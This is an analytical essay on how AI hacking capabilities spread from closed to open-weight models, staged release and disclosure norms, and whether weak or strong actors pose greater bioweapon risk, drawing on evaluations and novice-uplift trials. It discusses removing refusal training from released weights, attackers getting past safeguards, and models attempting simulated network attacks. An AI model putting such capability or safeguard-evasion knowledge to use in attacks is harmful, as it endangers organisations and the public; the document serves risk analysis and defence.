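The August figure doesn't establish that AI made anyone better at finding zero-days. Criminals may be finding more of them, as the May case suggests, and so may spies. But attackers may also be using up zero-days they already had. When AI-assisted researchers find flaws at record rates, an exploit that an agency is saving for next year may be useless by then, so it makes sense to use it now. AI would then have caused more attacks without making any attacker more capable. Investigators may also have become better at detecting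 zero-days, which would account for part of the rise.

Knowing who used the August zero-days would help to separate these explanations. In 2025, criminals used only nine of the 42 zero-days that Google could attribute. If criminals had used most of the 22 in August, and had found the flaws themselves, that would be much stronger evidence that the gap is closing than any individual case.

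## How dangerous AI capabilities spread from a few developers to many users

The attackers described in the NCSC's November notice ran their agents on cheap open-weight models, or used resold access to closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Hardly any of these attackers could have trained such a model themselves. A few companies trained the models, and the attackers had access to them within months.

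### From the laboratory to a home computer

A capability typically passes through five stages on its way from one developer to everybody.

| Stage | Example | Attackers who gain |
|---|---|---|
| Held inside a laboratory | Anthropic's Mythos Preview before April 2026 | Insiders, and spies able to steal the model |
| Offered to selected users | Mythos Preview from April | The same, plus anyone who takes over a selected user's account |
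| Sold generally | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from late April | People who can get past the safeguards, and their customers |
| Matched by an open-weight model | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in June | Anyone who can rent a server, including people whom safeguards used to stop |
| Run on cheap hardware | Models small enough for one graphics card | Individuals who want no seller or host watching them |

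The fourth stage, the release of a model's weights, makes the most difference. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it releases the weights (the model's parameters), according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. The attackers who gain most are probably those who can operate an agent but could not have persuaded a closed model to help them.

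Open models are also cheaper. UK AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. An attacker with $1,000, the budget of RAND's lowest attacker level, could afford 11 attempts with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far into the network as the others.

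Few people can run the largest open models at home. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill the memory of about 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes apiece. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier's general performance within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). An attacker could rent a bigger model long before those models catch up, so the main gain from the fifth stage is privacy.

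A thief can skip most of these stages by stealing the model's weights. A spy agency that stole them would presumably keep them to itself, but they could still spread later, as the iPhone exploit kit did even though its first users were careful.

### Why followers catch up while leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain much of this spread by the falling cost of training. In their model, a developer invests *i* dollars in computing and gets a model with performance

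*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

The function *f*<sub>h</sub> gives the number of computing operations a budget buys, and it improves as chips get cheaper. The function *f*<sub>a</sub> gives the performance those operations produce, and it improves as researchers find better training methods. When either function improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. This is called the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders usually reach new capabilities first. This is called the performance effect.

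The cost of training a model can fall steeply. Pilz and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that two years later another company said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. Suppose costs keep falling tenfold every two years, a model's score rises by one point for every tenfold increase in what the money buys, and some dangerous capability appears at a score of 10.

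| Developer's budget | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 9 | **10** | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| $10 million | 7 | 8 | 9 | **10** | 11 | 12 |
| $100,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | **10** |

The price of the capability falls from $1 billion in year 2 to $100,000 in year 10, but the largest developer stays four points ahead of the smallest. In practice, the leaders have also raised their budgets faster than everyone else, which widens the gap.

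The dates in the table apply only if people can use no models except those they train themselves. If the largest developer published its weights in year 2, someone with $100,000 would have the capability eight years earlier than the table shows. If the middle developer published its weights in year 6, that person would have it four years earlier. How soon individuals get a capability therefore depends mostly on when a developer first publishes the weights of a model that has it.

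Followers have also caught up much faster than this example implies. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about 9% as much training computation as OpenAI's GPT-5, yet it scored almost as well on a combined measure of ability less than six months later. At the table's rate, a reduction that large should have taken about two years. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but it would have to be very wrong to explain the difference between six months and two years.

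Developers behind the leaders may be improving their methods faster, or they may be copying the leaders' models. One way to copy is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits. That would make sense if closed models refuse to answer the most dangerous questions, because a distilled model would then have no such answers to train on.

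A leader's advantage also matters less when performance on a task has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been over 99% accurate for two decades, so a better model adds little. Breaking into a badly defended company may be a similar task. Once a cheap model can do it reliably, a far better model helps the company only if somebody uses it for defense.

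### How far behind the open models are

The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The actual gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily.

Most estimates of the lag are somewhat longer for security tasks. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short exercises as the best closed models released four months before it, and about as well on simulated network attacks as one released nearly seven months before. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the newer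 GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The gap seems to have narrowed since 2025, but these tests differ too much to show whether it is still narrowing.

A lag in months can also hide a large difference in what the models can do. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two main tests. In ExploitBench, a model receives known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome and has to develop exploits for them. The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

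| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that ran the attacker's own code, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network, out of ten | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench, still did better than GLM-5.2, which scored 24% and reached step 11 of the network attack. CAISI thinks GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for security work when it came out.

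An open model can be far behind the frontier and still be very useful to mass attackers. Kimi K3 failed on all 41 browser flaws, so it wouldn't help a spy who needs to take over one diplomat's browser. But a criminal who doesn't mind which company pays could use it to attack 100 networks like The Last Ones and, at the tested rate, take over about ten. The best closed models would take over 60 or 70, but ten may be enough for the criminal.

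Real networks would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms and was built with a route to the end. But the institutes tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, and customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so a novice who can't get past a refusal may be able to do more with this weaker open model than with the closed ones.

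### Adaptation buffers

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, treats the lag before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner argues that governments can track the most advanced systems by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. Keeping a fixed capability away from criminals, such as the ability to hack a power grid, is much harder because it gets cheaper every year. A government would have to watch more and more people, and would still fail eventually. Toner therefore prefers delaying the spread for a limited time and using the delay to strengthen defences. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly urge governments to reduce the harm that a given level of spread would cause, as well as trying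 to limit the spread.

The buffer lasts from when people can clearly foresee a capability until it is widely available, so better forecasting lengthens it as much as later release does. A few months can matter a great deal. Suppose vendors need three months to find and fix the flaws a new model can exploit, and machines then take an average of 63 days to get the patches, the figure used earlier. If an equally good open model appears after four months, 38% of machines have the patches by then, compared with 85% if it appears after seven months.

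To estimate this buffer, defenders need to know how soon open models will be as good as today's closed ones. The published lags instead show how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones. The two periods differ when progress is uneven. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on security tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. If closed models had kept to the old trend and open ones had stayed six or seven months behind it, an open model would match Mythos Preview around May or June 2027, more than a year after its launch. But the old trend may be a poor guide, because GPT-5.5 made a similar jump within weeks of that launch.

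The buffer could also end suddenly. Toner worries that new techniques could make models already in circulation much better at hacking, and something close to this happened in August. On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says it built the model from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the training that follows the initial, most general stage. The model's scores on exploitation tests more than doubled, and Z.ai wrote that its cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with the right methods and enough computing power could perhaps have made similar improvements without announcing them.

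### Giving defenders the model first

A developer can create a buffer deliberately by letting defenders use a model before it goes on sale. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to mythos.one, and about 40 more organisations that maintain critical software got access. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

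The model found flaws much faster than people could fix them. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
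| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as serious | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic reported without fully checking them. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance gives 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reports, or about 6%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust data it would not release.

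Both complaints have partial answers. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Publishing the details of unpatched flaws would also have helped attackers. But Anthropic admitted that slow patching was a problem, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Its partners could fix more flaws in software they controlled. Mozilla fixed 271 in Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

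Rivals matched Mythos Preview sooner than Anthropic's public estimate implied. In June, the company expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months. But OpenAI had begun selling GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about two or three weeks after the launch of Glasswing. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of UK AISI's expert-level security exercises, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The match was incomplete, since Mythos Preview was still the strongest on two tests of exploit writing in May. OpenAI's customers also faced safeguards. Still, Anthropic alone could not decide how long the head start would last. By May, criminals had used another model to find the zero-day that Google Threat Intelligence Group reported.

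Z.ai tried a much shorter version with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that selected partners got it first, and that only verified users were to get its most sensitive security functions. They quote an observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for such a delay.

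Maintainers took about two weeks, on average, to patch a single serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, so they could not have dealt with a long list in that time. Verification also works only on a service that Z.ai runs itself. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the company released the weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic kept requiring organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. Delaying the release set a useful precedent, but it probably protected few computers.

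### The defenders left out

The main objection to restricted release is that it protects those who least need help. Microsoft and JPMorganChase already employ large security teams, unlike a town council or a small clinic. Anthropic itself thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the roughly 200 participants in June were about 0.1% of it.

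Anthropic replies that its partners' software runs on everybody's computers. When a partner fixes a flaw in a browser, a clinic that uses the browser gets the repair without using the model. For most of the new partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic also sells less powerful models that can find many flaws. In three weeks, companies using one of them patched more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code.

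The reply is convincing for flaws in shared software, provided the clinic installs its updates. It doesn't cover a mistake in the clinic's own website or a password left in a public file, the familiar weaknesses that the agents in the NCSC's notice were looking for. Small defenders need somebody to check their systems and fix them. Access to Mythos Preview would not have met that need unless they had staff to act on its findings.

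Wider access has its own risk, because more attackers are likely to get in. If attackers controlled one account in every thousand, a programme with 200 members would probably have no such accounts, but one with 200,000 would have about 200. Anthropic would then need safeguards that reliably distinguish attacks from defensive work, and in June it said that no developer had them.

Countries, like small organisations, can lose access to advanced models. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner, even one living in the United States. The company could not quickly separate foreign customers from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone until 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that access to such models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw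 within days. They recommend open-weight models as one hedge, alongside guaranteed access and better basic security. This is a serious argument for open weights, even if releasing them also helps criminals.

### How far the analogy with publishing a flaw holds

AI developers borrowed much of their thinking about release from software security. When OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its GPT-2 text generator in 2019, it described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for reporting a flaw to the vendor before publishing it. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2 to show how easily a malicious group could make one. One of them objected that OpenAI's delay was much longer than the month or so that is usual for a software flaw.

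Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication norms which suit software flaws may not suit AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the vendor can usually write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Even without publication, somebody else would be fairly likely to find the flaw. Attacks that use AI often exploit people's habits instead of software flaws. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases.

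This reason is weaker for AI that hacks, because vendors can patch the software flaws it exploits. The better reason for doubt is that a model is useful against more than one flaw. In the worked example, mass attackers who started on the day of the patch did about 104,000 units of harm in total, after which the published details were worthless to them. If a model lets the same people exploit one new flaw every month, a year's worth of flaws would lead to about 1.2 million units of harm, and the model would still be as useful as it was at the start.

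Nobody can recall a published vulnerability report or a model's released weights. A single vendor can make the report useless by fixing the flaw it describes, but to make the model useless to attackers, defenders would have to fix every flaw it can find in every product still in use.

For some products, defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them. If Mozilla runs a model over Firefox before attackers do and repairs the flaws it finds, the model becomes much less useful for attacking Firefox. Programmers can also check new code before it reaches users. For well-maintained software, a restricted release of a model therefore resembles telling a vendor about a flaw before making it public, except that the AI developer tells hundreds of vendors at once. The resemblance is much weaker for an old home router whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates.

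A released model can also make other people's disclosures more dangerous. Mozilla publishes the code for its security fixes before Firefox users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, and that the victim needed to click only once. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000, which is within the budget of RAND's lowest level of attacker. Publishing fixes early was reasonably safe when few people could work out an attack from a fix. It became riskier once anyone could download a model to do it, and Mozilla had no say in the model's release.

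### "Others already have it" as a reason to release

Developers who want to publish a model sometimes argue that others already have the same capability. As with software flaws, it matters who those others are. When Mythos Preview appeared, at most a few rival laboratories and perhaps some intelligence agencies had the capability. After GPT-5.5 went on sale, paying customers had it too, but only with safeguards in place. Ordinary criminals did not have a downloadable model of that strength in either case.

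Shevlane and Dafoe urge researchers to consider how a publication would help all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable. In their account, the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A paper describing a new training method mainly helps groups that could almost have thought of it, while the model's weights help people who could never have paid for the training. A foreign state's ability to build the model anyway is therefore a weak argument for releasing the weights, because hardly any of the people who would gain most from them are states.

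Releasing an open-weight model gives attackers little that they lack when an equally capable one, with safeguards just as weak, is already available at a similar price. Kimi K3 did not meet this condition in July. It was clearly better than GLM-5.2, and UK AISI and CAISI list only closed models as having completed The Last Ones before Kimi K3 did.

Developers can justify a release by predicting that somebody else will soon release something as good. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers disregard this prediction and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. That seems too strict for a developer whose competitors follow no common rule, since the effect of its own release depends on theirs. But even an accurate prediction shows only that the delay from holding back would be limited. Moonshot had promised Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, and Z.ai's stronger GLM-5.3 followed about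 a month later. By waiting, Moonshot alone could have given defenders roughly one more month. The two companies could have given them much longer if both had waited, but each could have cited the other as its reason not to.

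## Whether many weak actors or a few strong ones pose the greater danger

When attackers want money, their numbers matter because many small losses add up. But with a weapon that could kill millions of people, a single success could do more harm than all the other attacks combined. Biological weapons are the usual example, and researchers disagree about whether many weak actors or a few strong ones pose the greater danger.

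The record of past attacks doesn't settle whether many weak actors or a few strong ones pose the greater danger. According to studies cited in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a biological or chemical attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds roughly three times as much expected harm as the one before, and most of the expected deaths come from attacks larger than any on record. If the pattern held at every size, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. The paper calls this extrapolation naive, since no attack has come near that size. The pattern also doesn't show who would carry out such an attack.

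### The risk chain

Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) models an attack as a chain of *N* steps from intention to biological event, all of which the actor must pass. Actors differ in power, which roughly means their resources. As power increases, the chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, rising steeply from close to zero for weak actors to close to certainty for strong ones. Weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

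In a simplified version, for each group of actors,

expected attacks = number of actors × share who try × (chance of passing one step)<sup>*N*</sup>

In an example with invented numbers, 100 of a million individuals attempt an attack, as do ten of a thousand organised groups and one of ten states. Each individual has a 20% chance of passing any given step, each group has a 50% chance, and the state has a 90% chance. If there are six steps, the expected number of successful attacks by individuals is 100 × 0.2<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.006.

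| Steps | 100 individuals | 10 organised groups | 1 state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.006 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.81 |

With six steps, the state accounts for about three quarters of expected attacks, although 100 times as many individuals are trying. With two steps, the individuals account for more than half. Sandberg and Nelson also conclude, more generally, that if a biological event occurred, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, but that weaker actors quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls.

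The actor most likely to carry out an attack may not be the one who gains most from new knowledge. If an AI model removes two of the six steps, the expected number of attacks rises 25-fold for the individuals, fourfold for the groups and by less than a quarter for the state. The state is still the most likely single source of an attack, but the individuals and groups account for more than 80% of the added risk, and most of that share comes from the groups.

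A powerful actor also doesn't have to be a state. If an attack took six steps and five of the 100 individuals were experts with an 80% chance of passing each one, those five alone would account for 1.3 expected attacks, more than the state. They would count as powerful actors in Sandberg and Nelson's model, whoever employed them, but averaging across all the individuals would obscure their higher chance of success.

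The steps may also differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest one then mostly determines what an actor can do. If each of the 100 individuals had a one-in-10,000 chance of completing one step, the expected number of attacks would be only 0.01, even if an AI guaranteed success at the other five.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that only highly resourced actors could produce a catastrophic agent. How a new organism spreads depends mostly on the environment it enters, so nobody can calculate it from the design, and finding out takes a large and expensive programme. Montague puts this step at tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. AI would not change this, because the actor would still lack data about the real world.

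Those multiples come from reasoning rather than measurement, and the argument covers only agents that are new to science. Montague expects the world to cope much better with a known disease such as smallpox, because doctors would already have vaccines and tests. But an outbreak that governments eventually contain can still kill a great many people. Montague also says Sandberg and Nelson found that weak actors together make up most of the danger, but their abstract reports nearly the opposite.

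### Someone in a large enough population

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known case for worrying about many weak actors. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because other scientists would have found it too. Nor could they have removed all the world's glass and metal. Most people would never have built a bomb, but a few would have, out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what would happen.

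Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". Threats of punishment do little to deter them. The Defense Science Board saw the same problem with deterrence in cyberspace.

The size of the population with access to the technology then matters enormously. If one person in a million would use it, the chance that at least one person does is

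1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>*n*</sup>

where *n* is the number of people who have it. The chance is 0.1% for a thousand people, 63% for a million and almost 100% for ten million.

A technology can threaten civilisation without being very easy to use if a single success does enough harm. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build a weapon. If the weapon is a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it is a disease that kills billions, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. Bostrom doesn't claim that such a technology exists, and leaves open whether one ever will.

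The argument also depends on how many people have the motive, which nobody knows. In the risk-chain example with two steps, if one individual in a million tried instead of one in 10,000, the expected number of attacks by individuals would fall from 4 to 0.04, far below the state's 0.81. People who want to kill indiscriminately may also be worse than average at patient, organised work.

Biological attacks have been very rare, which could mean that few people want to carry one out or that few can. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, favours the second explanation and therefore attributes most of the risk to the many people who might act if the technology became widely available. If attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out, better tools will change much less.

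Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, is some evidence for the second. It had also sought biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks it would probably have used them. But we can't infer from one cult how many others would try.

Warnings about amateurs predate chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes a claim from a 2003 article that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off", and a 2008 article about a possible future in which people of average intelligence create new organisms in their garages. Amateur biology grew, but no wave of attacks followed. That is a reason to distrust confident predictions about amateurs, although the earlier ones weren't about AI that could answer a beginner's questions.

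### What states can do, and what secrecy costs them

States can pay large teams for decades, build their own facilities and protect the work from the police, whom they control. The Soviet Union, for example, secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for almost two decades after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. A state can also cause a disaster accidentally. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

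Motive is the weaker part of the case. Bostrom finds a few powerful actors alarming when a technology gives ordinary leaders a strong reason to use it, for example because whoever strikes first wins. A contagious disease gives them much less reason, since it may spread back to the country that released it. Montague notes that weapons programmes have often chosen agents that aren't contagious because they are easier to control.

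Secrecy helps a state hide a programme from its enemies, but it makes the programme work worse. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that covert programmes suffer especially because secrecy limits the spread of knowledge among their staff. Scientists who can't discuss failed experiments with other teams will probably repeat those failures. A review of the later book, published on Eukaryote Writes Blog, adds that senior managers have to take their subordinates' results on trust.

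That book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. It covers the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes as well as Aum Shinrikyo's. According to a review on Eukaryote Writes Blog, all five produced little of military use despite enormous spending, though the reviewer had not checked the history.

This record weakens the claim that money and staff are enough. It provides less support for the claim that states are harmless, because a weapon too unreliable or uncontrollable for an army could still start an epidemic.

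The two views lead to different policies. Montague would put less effort into controlling what large numbers of people can obtain and more into intelligence work to find the few large programmes. The forum post recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and better safeguards on AI, which mainly obstruct people with few resources. Governments can do both, and the risk-chain example suggests they should, since a measure that stops every individual does not reduce the risk from the state.

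### The skill that papers don't convey

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that is hard to write down, so someone with written instructions for an experiment may still fail to carry it out. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, compares laboratory work to a trade that people have mostly learned through apprenticeship.

Tacit knowledge matters more when the material is alive. Organisms behave unpredictably because they respond to their surroundings and to how people handle them. *Barriers to Bioweapons* identifies lack of specialised knowledge as the greatest obstacle to making a weapon. Hiring a biologist doesn't necessarily provide that knowledge. George Mason University (2024), summarising a podcast with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, reports that even a thorough understanding of civilian work doesn't easily become weapons expertise.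 New tools, including AI, create new problems that take further expertise to solve.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that the same obstacles held back small programmes, including South Africa's and Aum Shinrikyo's. Aum had money and motive but could not develop the biological weapons it wanted. If knowledge resides in a team that has worked together for years, neither a publication nor a single recruit can transfer it.

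In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it, but diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but think that biosecurity specialists rely too much on beginners' inexperience as a safeguard, since some kinds of misuse may need only basic skills.

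They also point out that many people already have those skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and some 7,500 students enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. Most of them learned with teachers and working equipment, which a lone attacker might lack. But the concern about large numbers of attackers applies to these graduates at least as much as to complete novices, and most recent trials tested novices.

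### Trials with novices

The largest trial so far took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represented work with viruses. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

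| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate the researchers had assumed | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Completion rate that experts and forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual completion rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Success at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Five of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks, as did four of the 77 people with it. This is good evidence that the models of the time didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help. With so few successes, the results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it 2.6-fold. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

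Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. If AI raised the chance of passing each of five independent steps 1.4-fold, it would raise the chance of passing them all more than fivefold. This calculation only illustrates how gains multiply across steps, since the trial found no rise in completion of the actual sequence.

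The results give some support to both sides of the argument over tacit knowledge. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. That fits Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though they had eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows the hand movements.

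A reanalysis suggests that bad advice was also to blame. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. One core task began with a choice that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but the reanalysis found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

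So what looked like a lack of practical skill was partly due to errors in the advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

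Results are much stronger when the whole task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten had no scientific background and did several written and multiple-choice tests over two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did programming tasks, usually one each. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Such a test measures answers, so some of the improvement may come from novices copying the model's answers.

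Other laboratory trials have been tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two. One, which Anthropic ran with eight people in 2025, found no evidence of uplift. The other, a pilot with ten people, favoured the AI group but was too small to be conclusive.

In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the developer Reflection describes a trial comparing how much its new model, Beam, and the existing Kimi K3 help a novice write a plan for hypothetical work on a dangerous pathogen. This comparison is more useful for decisions about release because it measures what the new model would add to what people can already get. But the trial was small, its results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

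The trials also supplied things that an attacker would have to find alone. Hong and colleagues gave participants a laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks. Success would therefore not have shown that anyone could carry out a whole project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, and the models are now better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

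None of these trials tested the people who may gain most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training may benefit more than novices, which would be a case of amplification. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that in September 2026 Anthropic described five worrying cases of people using Claude for biology, all involving scientists. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, so they are not a representative sample, and research that could help with a weapon often has a legitimate purpose. Still, the cases suggest that trials should not study only novices.

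Even a perfect trial would measure only part of the risk. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to convert test results into a probability of attack, using historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. Its main scenario assumes AI helps science graduates with both planning and laboratory work. According to the report, experts disagree a good deal about how seriously to take lone attackers.

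### Why evidence about hacking doesn't settle the question

An exploit is a file, and a copy works as well as the original, which is how the Coruna iPhone kit could end up with thieves. A written laboratory procedure is much less like a finished tool, because whoever receives it still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Expertise is therefore harder to package in biology than in software.

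Hackers also lose less time when an attempt fails. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A hacker's software might make 100 attempts in an afternoon. If each attempt in a laboratory took two weeks, 100 would take nearly four years. The hacker usually learns at once whether an attempt worked, while someone growing cells may wait days to find out that the cells have died, and still not know why.

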